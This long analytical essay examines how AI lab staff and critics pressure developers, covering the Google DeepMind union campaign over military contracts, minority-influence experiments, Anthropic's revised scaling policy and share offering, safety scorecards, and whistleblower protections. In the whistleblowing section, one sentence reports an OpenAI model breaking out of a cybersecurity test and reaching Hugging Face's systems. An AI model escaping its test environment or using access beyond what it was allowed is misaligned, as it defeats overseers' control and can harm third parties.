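In 2018, after staff protested over a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, Google committed not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that commitment from its website in February 2025. About 300 London employees of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, then sought to join the Communication Workers Union, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind staff plan to join union against military AI*. The union said their main concerns were ethical, not financial.

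Staff had already tried easier methods. A software developer quoted in The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* said management had ignored a couple of petitions, each with hundreds of signatures. When employees raised the matter at company meetings, they got "non-answers" prepared by the communications team. The developer added that many colleagues felt betrayed because they had joined to work on AI that would benefit humanity. In the social identity model's terms, these employees had a strong sense of injustice and a shared identity, but the petitions had given them little evidence of efficacy.

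People can share a concern without knowing how to act on it. In 2024 Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who later resigned, learned about Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* recounts that she bought a "Palestine hoodie" and wore it to the office, but did not know what else to do. She started organising only after a departing colleague put her in touch with the people planning the union drive.

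In April 2026 the CWU's members at DeepMind voted 98 per cent in favour of seeking recognition, which obliges an employer to negotiate with a union on behalf of a defined group of workers, known as the bargaining unit. The voters had already chosen to join a union and, as Nolan pointed out, the wider staff did not vote. The result therefore shows that the members were united, but not how many other employees agreed with them.

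The following month the CWU and a second union, Unite, wrote to management to request recognition. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, the workers wanted Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI, restore the 2018 commitment, create an independent ethics body, and give individuals the right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

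The company turned down the request on 19 May but offered to meet through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explained that under British rules the offer opened a negotiating period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend. The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that management had sent human resources and labour relations staff, who treated the matter as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Those staff had no authority over military contracts.

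On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the independent tribunal that can order an employer to recognise a union. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, quotes a spokesman's reply that DeepMind respected employees' right to make an informed decision about joining a union, had listened to those for and against, and had acted in good faith throughout. At the beginning of December the staff had still not voted.

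### How the ballot works

The CAC's guide to *Statutory Recognition* sets out the rules for applications received from 30 October 2026, including this one. The CAC can accept an application only if at least 10 per cent of the proposed bargaining unit belong to the union. It may recognise the union without a ballot if more than half belong. If there is a ballot, the union wins if a majority of those who vote support recognition. Before the Employment Rights Act 2025 changed the law, a union also needed yes votes from at least 40 per cent of the whole unit, so employees who didn't vote made winning harder.

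How many people these percentages represent depends on the size of the unit. Bot Mutiny gives roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, while *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) gives 1,200 employees in London. These figures may count the same office differently, and the number will remain uncertain until the parties agree on the unit or the CAC decides it.

| | Unit of 1,000 | Unit of 1,200 |
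|---|---|---|
| Members needed for the CAC to accept the application | 100 | 120 |
| Members needed for possible recognition without a ballot | 501 | 601 |
| Yes votes needed to win if half the unit votes | 251 | 301 |
| Minimum yes votes under the old 40 per cent rule | 400 | 480 |

If the 300 employees of 2025 all joined and stayed, the unions would easily pass the first test, and they would need few other votes to win a ballot in which half the unit voted. That is a large assumption, because many people in the Dutch survey supported the cause but stayed at home. Steinhorn says the organisers hope more than half the office will vote.

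A secret ballot also largely avoids Granovetter's problem, because nobody has to be seen acting first. An employee who would never join a public protest can vote yes without colleagues or managers knowing.

But the process is slow. The CAC has 10 working days to decide whether to accept an application. The parties then have 20 more to agree on the bargaining unit. If they can't agree, the CAC has another 10 to decide it. If DeepMind's case takes all of that time without extensions, the unit will be settled in mid-January 2027, and any ballot would come after that.

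Who belongs in the bargaining unit can become a separate dispute. UK staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, who organised through the same CWU branch, had a CAC hearing scheduled for 29 October on that question alone, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). To win at DeepMind, the employer could argue for a wider unit that included more people the organisers had never met. The CAC must give priority to whether a unit is compatible with effective management.

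Applying too early is risky because once the CAC has accepted an application, the same union can't apply again for substantially the same unit for three years, even if it withdraws. A union that isn't confident of winning may do better to spend a few more months recruiting, unless it expects its position to weaken. Some DeepMind employees do expect that, and told Steinhorn they wanted to unionise before companies could claim that automation had made researchers replaceable.

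### What a recognised union could bargain over

Statutory recognition requires an employer to negotiate with the union over pay, hours and holidays, and to consult it about training. It does not cover Google's choice of military customers, so winning the ballot would not oblige the company to negotiate about that. Even on pay, the company could negotiate without reaching an agreement.

Management has kept to this narrow view of what bargaining covers. In May a spokesperson said that DeepMind had declined to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The reply did not address the demands about military use. By December, according to the employees who spoke to Steinhorn, the company was arguing that staff could negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts and technologies they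 worked on. This account of the argument is slightly too narrow, because the law covers all pay, but the company is right that it cannot be forced to discuss military contracts.

A Google spokeswoman said of the contracts in April that the company was proud to support national security and remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The organisers want firmer limits. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* says that Google and the other companies have no right under the Pentagon agreements to veto how the government uses their technology.

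An employer can agree to bargain over more than the statutory list, and the two sides can still reach a voluntary agreement after an application has gone to the CAC. The four demands differ in how well they would fit into such an agreement. British law's general definition of collective bargaining includes the allocation of work between employees, so a right to decline certain projects looks like a normal subject for a union agreement. A ban on selling to the US military seems a harder fit, because it is a decision about customers and employers rarely share those decisions.

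Recognition could still help indirectly with the larger demands. It would give the staff elected representatives and regular meetings with management, and the union could offer to accept less on pay in return for an ethics clause. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff influence had never been very direct and had come from making controversial projects too costly to continue. This is Luders's disruption cost, and an organised workforce can raise it even on subjects that the law leaves out of bargaining. In May, Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) noted the legal limits but suggested that the union could be a public relations problem and might lead Google to slow its investment in Britain, which would also hurt the staff.

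Steinhorn's sources think the staff have a lot of leverage, because DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace and the company worries about losing them. These sources are organisers and a former organiser, so they have reason to sound confident. But current and former employees who spoke to Fortune thought that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened workers since 2018. Both views could be correct, since a laboratory may compete hard for a few hundred researchers while its parent company cuts thousands of other jobs.

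A union can get results without formal recognition. According to traeai, the Alphabet Workers Union in the United States has negotiated agreements for Google contractors even though Alphabet, Google's parent company, does not recognise it. Because those agreements concerned contractors, they are weak evidence that an unrecognised union could change military policy.

### Dismissal, fear and division

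An employer can stop a campaign early by removing the people who start it. In April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and California against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract shared by Google and Amazon. Google fired 28 people, then more the following week, and kept the contract. The campaign group No Tech for Apartheid put the total number fired at about 50. Google said everyone it fired had taken part in disruptive activity, but the group disputed this.

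The fifty people Google dismissed were a tiny share of its workforce of about 180,000, but in Granovetter's model the people who act first have a disproportionate effect. Dismissing them removes the people with the lowest thresholds and probably raises the thresholds of colleagues who are watching. The dismissals also publicised the Nimbus contract. Liguori first heard of it because of them and later organised in London. Her case alone can't show whether the dismissals created more opposition than they suppressed.

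British law gives union organisers some protection. Once the CAC has accepted an application, an employer may not dismiss or threaten workers to influence the outcome. If it does, the CAC can order a new ballot, or declare the union recognised straight away if the employer dismissed a union official. Before an application is accepted, other legislation protects workers from dismissal for union membership and activities. These protections do not make it safe for an employee to occupy an office, as the Nimbus protesters did.

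Employees can be afraid to speak openly even when nobody has threatened them. The DeepMind employees who spoke to journalists while still working there generally asked for anonymity. Steinhorn reports that their contracts barred them for life from criticising the company, although the company was looking to amend this after Liguori made it public. The unions try to reduce the risk by keeping names from the employer. In its *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, part of a wider recognition campaign, Unite the Union promises that Google will not receive any details of those who sign. When the CAC checks membership, it compares the union's list with the employer's and reports only numbers.

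The DeepMind organisers have also avoided having a public leader, partly inspired by a Serbian student movement, so management has nobody obvious to single out. But if people's willingness to act depends on seeing others act, keeping supporters anonymous makes colleagues less likely to join. Publishing the number of supporters without their names avoids part of this problem, though a number from an organiser is less convincing than seeing a colleague take part.

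People who agree to organise may still want different things. Anger about Gaza drove much of the organising at DeepMind, but one organiser told Steinhorn they had joined out of concern about authoritarian governments in general, including that of the United States. Other Google workers in Britain have more conventional complaints. Unite the Union's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* cites the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations, pay and grievance procedures. A campaign that combined both kinds of complaint could recruit more people, but some who joined over pay might not strike over a military contract.

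Employees also have other unions to choose from. In autumn 2026 Google signed an agreement that lets Prospect, a rival union, meet and recruit staff in Google's offices. The agreement followed a new legal right of access for unions, according to ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*. It covers about 7,000 employees but excludes DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google grants Prospect access to 7,000 UK employees*. Access gives a union much less than recognition would, and Google said the agreement was meant to comply with the law while preserving "direct dialogue" with staff. If employees divide between the unions, neither may have enough members in any one unit for recognition.

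AI safety researchers are most likely to divide over which danger matters most. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States worried more about AI's risk to human survival than about military contracts, and thought this worry might produce a separate union movement. Liguori sees the focus on "rogue" models as a distraction that lets executives avoid responsibility for decisions they are making now. People who disagree about this will struggle to write a joint statement on the purpose of AI.

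Employees with different concerns may find it easier to agree on a right to refuse work, since each could use it for their own reasons. One person could refuse to work on a targeting system, and another could refuse to train a model with inadequate safeguards. Such a right would have little effect on the company as long as few people used it and colleagues could take over their work. That makes the right easier to win but limits what it would change.

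## Appealing to norms and to the organisation's own promises

A group can start changing its colleagues' minds with far fewer people than the majority a union needs to win a ballot. It can also hold an organisation to rules the organisation already accepts, including those it wrote itself. Both approaches cost little compared with a strike or a lawsuit, so groups tend to try them early.

### What a consistent minority can do

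Serge Moscovici, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux published the best-known experiments on minority influence in 1969. Groups of six looked at 36 blue slides of varying brightness, and each person named the colour aloud. Two of the six worked for the researchers and called the slides green. Everyone had first passed a colour-vision test in front of the others, so the four real participants could not attribute the green answers to colour blindness.

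When the two said green every time, the real participants also said green in 8.42 per cent of their answers, or about three slides in 36. When the two said green on 24 slides and blue on the other 12, the figure was 1.25 per cent. In groups with no minority it was 0.25 per cent. Consistency made a large difference, but even a consistent minority changed few answers. About a third of the people who heard the consistent minority said green at least once.

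In a second experiment, participants afterwards judged blue-green shades in private. Those who had heard the consistent minority called more of the ambiguous shades green, and the shift was greater among people who had not said green aloud. Moscovici argued that a minority that never wavers looks certain, so others start to wonder what it has seen, whereas they can dismiss a minority as confused if its answers vary.

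In 1994 Wendy Wood and colleagues combined almost 100 studies of minority influence. Minorities had more influence when people saw them as consistent. Their influence was greatest on opinions that people gave in private and that related only indirectly to the minority's argument. It was weaker on the exact point in dispute and on what people said in public, perhaps because people did not want to be seen siding with a deviant group.

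Suppose two engineers argue at every launch review for a longer safety test. On this evidence, they may never hear a colleague agree with them, even though some colleagues have begun to ask harder questions about other tests. They could easily conclude that they have failed and stop too soon. Private sympathy does not delay a launch, though, so somebody eventually has to agree with them in front of a manager.

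### How large a committed minority has to be

In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues tested how many people it takes to overturn an established habit. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round the computer paired people at random and showed them a photograph of a face, and each person typed a name for it. Partners earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Soon everyone in each group was using the same name.

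The researchers then added people who always used the same alternative name, whatever their partners did. These committed minorities made up roughly 15 to 35 per cent of a group. Hardly anyone else switched for good when the minority was below about 25 per cent, but at or above that level most or all of the group adopted the new name. In one case, a single extra person made the difference between failure and success.

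The threshold of a quarter can vary. In the researchers' own model, it was higher when people took more past rounds into account.

The experiment resembles some parts of company life better than others. The Week's *Anthropic* puts the developer's workforce at about 5,300, so a quarter would be 1,325 people. The experiment does not show that this many employees could change the company's launch policy. Its participants did not care which name won, nobody was in charge, and nobody tried to stop the minority. Executives do care when a model comes out, and they can decide without a majority and dismiss employees.

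A working habit within a team is a closer match to Moscovici's experiments. If three people in a team of twelve always write up failed tests, the others may find it awkward not to, and no executive has to approve the change. Unlike the strangers in those experiments, colleagues meet repeatedly, so a minority has time to show that it is consistent, but others also have time to punish it.

### Raising an issue with management

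For a decision that only senior managers can take, employees have to get their attention. In 1993 the management scholars Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford called this issue selling. They reasoned that top managers have far more problems in front of them than they can consider, so an issue that nobody promotes well may get no answer at all. In 2001 Dutton, Ashford and two colleagues analysed 82 accounts of such attempts by managers at a hospital, and in 2015 Ashford and James Detert turned this line of research into practical advice in *Get the Boss to Buy In*. For a researcher who wants a second round of tests before a model's release, the steps would be roughly these:

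1. Find out who can order the tests, what that person is trying to achieve, and how similar proposals have fared.
2. Frame the tests as a way to reach a goal the person already has, such as keeping a large customer. Ask for something small enough to approve now, such as a trial on one model.
3. Involve people the decision-maker trusts, and those who would have to do the extra work, before the formal meeting.
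4. Choose the time. A proposal has a better chance before managers have announced the release date, or just after a test has gone wrong.
5. Bring a plan with a cost and a named person to run it, and return to the subject if the first answer is no.

Most of this evidence is managers' own accounts of what worked, and they may credit their tactics for decisions that had other causes. The advice does fit Luders's cost comparison, since a small trial has a lower concession cost than a new policy.

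Scott Sonenshein found in 2006 that employees who pressed social issues often used more business language in public than in their own thinking. People with moral concerns may not need to do this. David Mayer and colleagues reported in *The Money or the Morals?* (2019) that moral language was more persuasive when the person raising the issue tied it to the organisation's own values or mission, apparently because managers expected to feel guilty about ignoring it. If an AI developer describes its purpose as the safe development of AI, for example, its staff can quote that purpose when they raise concerns.

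Some employees appeal to their organisation's norms for years. In 1995, Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully used the term "tempered radicals" for such people, who are committed both to their organisation and to a cause at odds with its culture. They look for small wins, speak the language of both sides, and keep ties with people outside the firm who share the cause. Both sides may call them hypocrites. They also risk co-optation, because someone who always argues for the cause in terms of customer retention may slowly come to care mainly about retention. Ties outside the firm help them notice when this is happening.

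In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith wrote about safety-minded people who work at developers when he was about to join one himself. He showed the post to the communications staff of his old and new employers before publishing it, and said that he spoke only for himself. Tempered radicals often have to make compromises of this kind. Readers can't tell whether he would have written anything differently without them.

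### Holding an organisation to its word

People outside an organisation can also appeal to its stated principles. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink named this accountability politics in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), a study of international campaigns. Once a government has publicly committed itself to a principle, campaigners can expose the gap between what it said and what it does.

The Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975, which included a commitment to respect human rights. The following year, dissidents formed the Moscow Helsinki Group and began reporting violations to the other governments that had signed. The Soviet government had already accepted the principles, and its own newspapers had printed the text, so the dissidents did not need to argue that it should accept them.

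A critic normally has to show both that an organisation should do something and that it has not done it. If the organisation has already promised to do it, the critic only has to show the second. But a promise does not ensure compliance. The Soviet authorities imprisoned or exiled many of the group's members, and the group disbanded in 1982. Emerson's account of norms implies that reminding an organisation of its promise works through the people who would side against it.

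Weaker groups can hold an organisation to a promise only if the promise is precise. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* relays a Financial Times report that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, governments and leading developers had agreed that governments should have a role in testing models before release. They did not specify which models or how much notice, so it would be hard to show that Anthropic had broken its word. The government did not complain either, and a spokesperson said that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic.

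People must also be able to see the breach, and some of them must matter to the organisation. All three conditions were nearly met in autumn 2026, after someone leaked a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. Anthropic had said since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only if it passed a very strong federal standard. Critics thought the draft would override a good deal of state law without setting such a standard. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company would revise the wording to better match its published framework and to make clear that states kept a role in areas such as standards for independent evaluators.

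In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger thezvi argued that this reply was inadequate because it dealt with details and not with the decision to circulate such a draft. Critics had still won a concession within days. The company needed the goodwill of legislators, and it gave up almost nothing by rewording a discussion draft.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

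A promise that would take a much greater sacrifice to keep is a harder test of whether such appeals work. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the protections its models would need at each level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. It would have had to pause even if its competitors carried on.

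On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that dropped this commitment. *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, describes the new terms and the dispute over them. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections could set the pace. It promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that the rewrite was not a U-turn.

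| | Policy of 2023 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic would stop or slow down | If it lacked the protections required for the next capability level | It would consider a delay if it was in the lead and judged that its progress materially raised the risk of catastrophe |
| What a critic would have to prove | That a model had reached the level and the protections were missing | That Anthropic was in the lead, that it believed the risk was materially higher, and that it had not considered a delay |
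| Regular public reporting | Smaller part of the policy | Risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances |

The company's reason deserves some weight, because in the invented example of a six-week delay, nearly all of the concession cost came from rivals who carried on. But Anthropic knew about competition in 2023, and a pledge to pause alone was valuable because it applied even if rivals carried on. Critics replied that Anthropic had made any slowdown depend on its own position in the race. Anthropic also judges both that position and the risk, so critics would find it very hard to show that it had breached the new terms.

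The old pledge was also weaker than it sounded, because Anthropic assessed its own models and could always revise the policy. Some promises in the new version are easier to check than any they replaced, because anyone can see whether a risk report has appeared on time. Broadly, Anthropic replaced one demanding promise that it might never have had to keep with several less demanding ones that it has to keep regularly.

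Critics differed over what had been lost. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said that Anthropic's policies had focused on possible catastrophes from the start and paid too little attention to harm from existing systems. In her view, the company was dropping a "veneer of safety". People who share that view are unlikely to campaign for the old pledge to be restored.

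The criticism has not restored the pledge. Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four more times by 8 July, and in October Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, was still complaining about the abandoned commitment. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei replied publicly and at length, listing decisions that had disadvantaged Anthropic, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Few critics get such an explanation from a chief executive, but Calvin's complaint did not change the policy.

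Anthropic delayed its next model nine months after dropping the pledge, so a developer can evidently hold back without having promised to. But if Anthropic had decided not to delay, outsiders would have had no commitment to cite, and they still have none for next time.

### The statement against Anthropic's share offering

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories wrote that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused it of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning of the dangers, using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public, and quietly weakening its pledges.

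The National counted at least 80 signatories, including the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. Some want AI development to slow down, while others, such as Guillaume Verdon, want it to speed up. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, attributed this range of views to vague wording. Verdon worried that Anthropic would use regulation to hold back other companies, a form of regulatory capture. He and Tegmark could agree that Anthropic was untrustworthy, but probably not on what it should do next.

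The statement had no visible effect on the offering. Anthropic first proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, then sold 980 million shares at $83 (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The shares closed about 17 per cent higher on the first day, even though American share indexes had fallen to their lowest in seven months (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

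Investors had become more cautious about Anthropic, but earlier and for other reasons. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that in early October prospective buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. They cut their estimates after a briefing on its finances, and again after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reports that the shares dipped below their IPO-day price within a week of the listing. By then investors had plenty of other news to react to, and we can't observe whether the price would have been slightly higher without the statement.

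One likely reason for the weak result is that the statement contained no demand, so Anthropic had nothing to concede. Exame points out that the signatories also made no concrete request of investors. Tegmark came closest to making one when he separately urged people to think twice before investing.

Investors were also an unpromising audience. Anthropic had already warned them in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose existential risks, and had told them that each version of its Claude model speeds up work on the next. The signatories considered this acceleration reckless, but an investor may well see it as a competitive advantage. Investors who were troubled could only refuse to buy shares, or sell them later, because ordinary shareholders would have no say in how the company is run, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

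The timing was good for publicity but bad for negotiation. Anthropic published its preliminary prospectus on 26 October and could still amend it for the next three weeks, so critics could have asked for a specific addition, such as a plain account of the dropped pledge. By 18 November the sale was nearly complete. Anthropic could also use the rules that limit what a company may say during an offering as an excuse for silence, as it had when the Los Angeles Times asked for comment in October.

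A week after the listing, Amodei published a long defence of his views. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, he was responding to an Axios article about whether humans should hand decisions to AI, rather than to the statement. He accepted that society "may want limits" on AI that improves itself, but did not propose where to set them. The delay to Anthropic's next model followed on 30 November, after OpenAI's own delays, so the statement was at most one influence among several.

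The list of signatories may be more informative about Anthropic's critics than about its shareholders. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and organised the campaign, said that many AI safety groups agreed privately but would not sign for fear of losing relationships or future funding. He named none of them, so outsiders can't check the claim. Emerson's theory would predict such reluctance among groups that depend on a developer for money or access. But Nathan Lambert, who advocates openly available models and also thinks that Anthropic seeks power, declined because he found the wording too strong.

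### Whether shaming teaches firms to promise less

Anthropic drew this criticism partly because it had promised more than its rivals. Brayden King and Mary-Hunter McDonnell found in *Good Firms, Good Targets* (2015) that activists were more likely to target companies with good reputations. Executives who notice this may decide to promise nothing. The pattern has exceptions. Fortune reported in September 2026 that departing researchers had mostly criticised OpenAI publicly and had largely spared Anthropic.

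Suppose a developer's pledge earns it trust from customers and recruits worth $50 million. Keeping the pledge would cost nothing unless rivals sped up, when it would cost $150 million. Breaking it would cost $20 million if the criticism was mild and $200 million if it was severe.

| | 30% chance that rivals speed up | 40% chance that rivals speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Mild criticism | Makes the pledge, breaks it if rivals speed up (expected gain $44 million) | Makes the pledge, breaks it if rivals speed up (expected gain $42 million) |
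| Severe criticism | Makes the pledge and keeps it (expected gain $5 million) | Makes no pledge (it would expect to lose $10 million) |

Severe criticism prevents one promise, in the bottom right-hand corner, but the developer would have broken it as soon as keeping it became expensive. In the left-hand column, the same criticism makes an unreliable promise reliable. On these figures, the objection that shaming reduces the number of promises is correct, but not all the lost promises were worth having.

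Some promises that organisations don't make for fear of criticism might have been useful, because a promise can do good before anyone breaks it. GovAI notes that safety frameworks of the kind Anthropic introduced became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. If fear of criticism had kept Anthropic from publishing its policy in 2023, legislators would have had less to build on.

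Companies in other industries do go quiet. The climate consultancy South Pole reported in 2022 that roughly a quarter of the surveyed companies with science-based climate targets did not plan to publicise them. South Pole has a commercial interest in the subject, but academic research has found similar behaviour. W. Chad Carlos and Ben Lewis found in *Strategic Silence* (2018) that firms were more likely to keep quiet about a sustainability listing they had earned when publicity might invite charges of hypocrisy. These firms hid good conduct, which is less worrying than abandoning it, but their silence makes it harder to hold them to their standards.

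Anthropic's case only partly supports the objection. The company blamed competition, not its critics, for the end of its pledge. Another of Calvin's complaints may be better evidence. He says Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. If he is right, the company promised less where the law could enforce its promises. That would be an effect of enforcement in general, of which shaming is a mild form.

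### Scorecards

Critics can weaken the incentive to avoid making promises by scoring every organisation against the same list, whether or not it promised everything on it. Suppose one developer makes ten safety promises and keeps eight, while another makes two and keeps both. A critic who counts only broken promises will attack the first developer and ignore the second. If the critic scores both against the same list of ten, the first gets 8 and the second gets 2.

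Several groups now publish scorecards of this kind. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model, was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had disclosed, so a zero may mean that a company had poor security or that it had not disclosed its practices. Companies with good practices therefore have a reason to describe them.

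The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades developers on their conduct and plans as well as their promises. In its July 2025 edition, Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+. Sixteen months later Tegmark, the institute's chair, signed the statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. The two judgements are compatible, because the best of a group can still fall short of an absolute standard. But ranking developers makes it easier for a company to advertise its first place and leave out its grade.

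Evidence that ratings change conduct comes mainly from other industries. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied several hundred American firms when a rating agency extended its environmental ratings to companies it had not covered before. Firms that received poor ratings then improved their environmental performance more than other firms did, especially where improvement was cheap or promised larger benefits. Chatterji and Toffel could measure this because American factories had to report their toxic emissions to the government. Outsiders have no comparable figures for most of what happens inside an AI developer, and often have to rely on what the company or its employees choose to tell them.

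## Disclosing what insiders know

Employees can see things that a scorecard can't include, such as which tests the company ran, what it found, and who decided to go ahead anyway. A junior researcher with no say over a release may therefore have information that a regulator, a journalist or a large customer badly wants. In Emerson's terms, the researcher gains leverage by giving that information to someone the developer depends on.

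The management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli defined whistleblowing in 1985 as current or former members of an organisation disclosing illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to people who may be able to act. By this definition, a researcher who tells either a senior manager or a newspaper about a skipped test is blowing the whistle. The choice of recipient matters a great deal because a disclosure, unlike a strike, can't be taken back.

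### Who exposes wrongdoing, and what it costs them

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the frauds that the companies did not reveal themselves, more than industry regulators (13 per cent), the media (13 per cent), auditors (10 per cent) or the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (7 per cent).

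Employees probably knew about far more frauds than they exposed, and they had good reason to keep quiet. In 82 per cent of cases with a named employee, the employee said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their responsibilities.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. The US False Claims Act lets people who expose fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. The study covers only frauds that came to light.

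Near and Miceli proposed in 1995 that a report is more likely to stop wrongdoing when the person making it and the person receiving it both have credibility and power, the evidence is clear, and the practice is plainly illegal. They expected the most resistance from organisations that depended on the practice. An accountant who reports a colleague's false expenses has most of these advantages, but a researcher who reports that their company is releasing models too fast has few, because the evidence is a matter of judgement and the company's income depends on releases.

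Retaliation is common but far from universal. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, surveyed them in 1992 and 2010. In both years, about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had faced reprisals or threats. That share is much lower than 82 per cent, probably because few of these reports threatened an employer as much as a major fraud case does.

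Near and Miceli found in 1986 that retaliation was more likely when whistleblowers lacked management's support, reported serious wrongdoing, or went outside the organisation. Going outside may provoke retaliation, but some whistleblowers do so because their managers have already punished them.

### Dangers that break no law

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries and kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws protect only people who report illegal conduct. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that many of the most serious AI risks fall outside these laws because they are not yet illegal.

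Their example is an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suppose an employee had foreseen this and warned a government agency. The employee would have been reporting a danger before any break-in had happened, and it is unclear whether any law would have protected them.

New safety laws narrow the gap by making some dangerous practices illegal. California's SB 53, for example, requires large AI developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, so a developer that skips a test it promised may be breaking the law. But each developer writes its own plan, and one that promises less leaves its employees with fewer violations to report.

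### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from ever criticising the company. Employees who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement prohibited even criticism based entirely on public facts, which a confidentiality agreement would not cover. It also barred people who signed from revealing that it existed, so they could not warn colleagues who were about to leave.

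Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues put the value of his equity at nearly $2 million, and he said it made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. His refusal left him free to talk about the terms.

OpenAI backed down within a week. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, and that he had not known about the clause. Piper then published documents Altman had signed in 2023, which gave the company wide powers over former employees' equity. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from the non-disparagement terms unless it had also agreed not to disparage them. It promised to remove such terms from its standard exit papers. In June it agreed to let former employees take part in its share sales on the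 same terms as current staff. Equity in a private company can be hard to sell outside such sales. Former employees still had to keep OpenAI's secrets.

On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them withheld their names. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover risks that were still legal. They asked developers to:

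- stop using non-disparagement agreements, or threats to people's equity, to prevent criticism about risks
- set up an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- let employees criticise the company publicly about risks, as long as they protect trade secrets
- refrain from punishing employees who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

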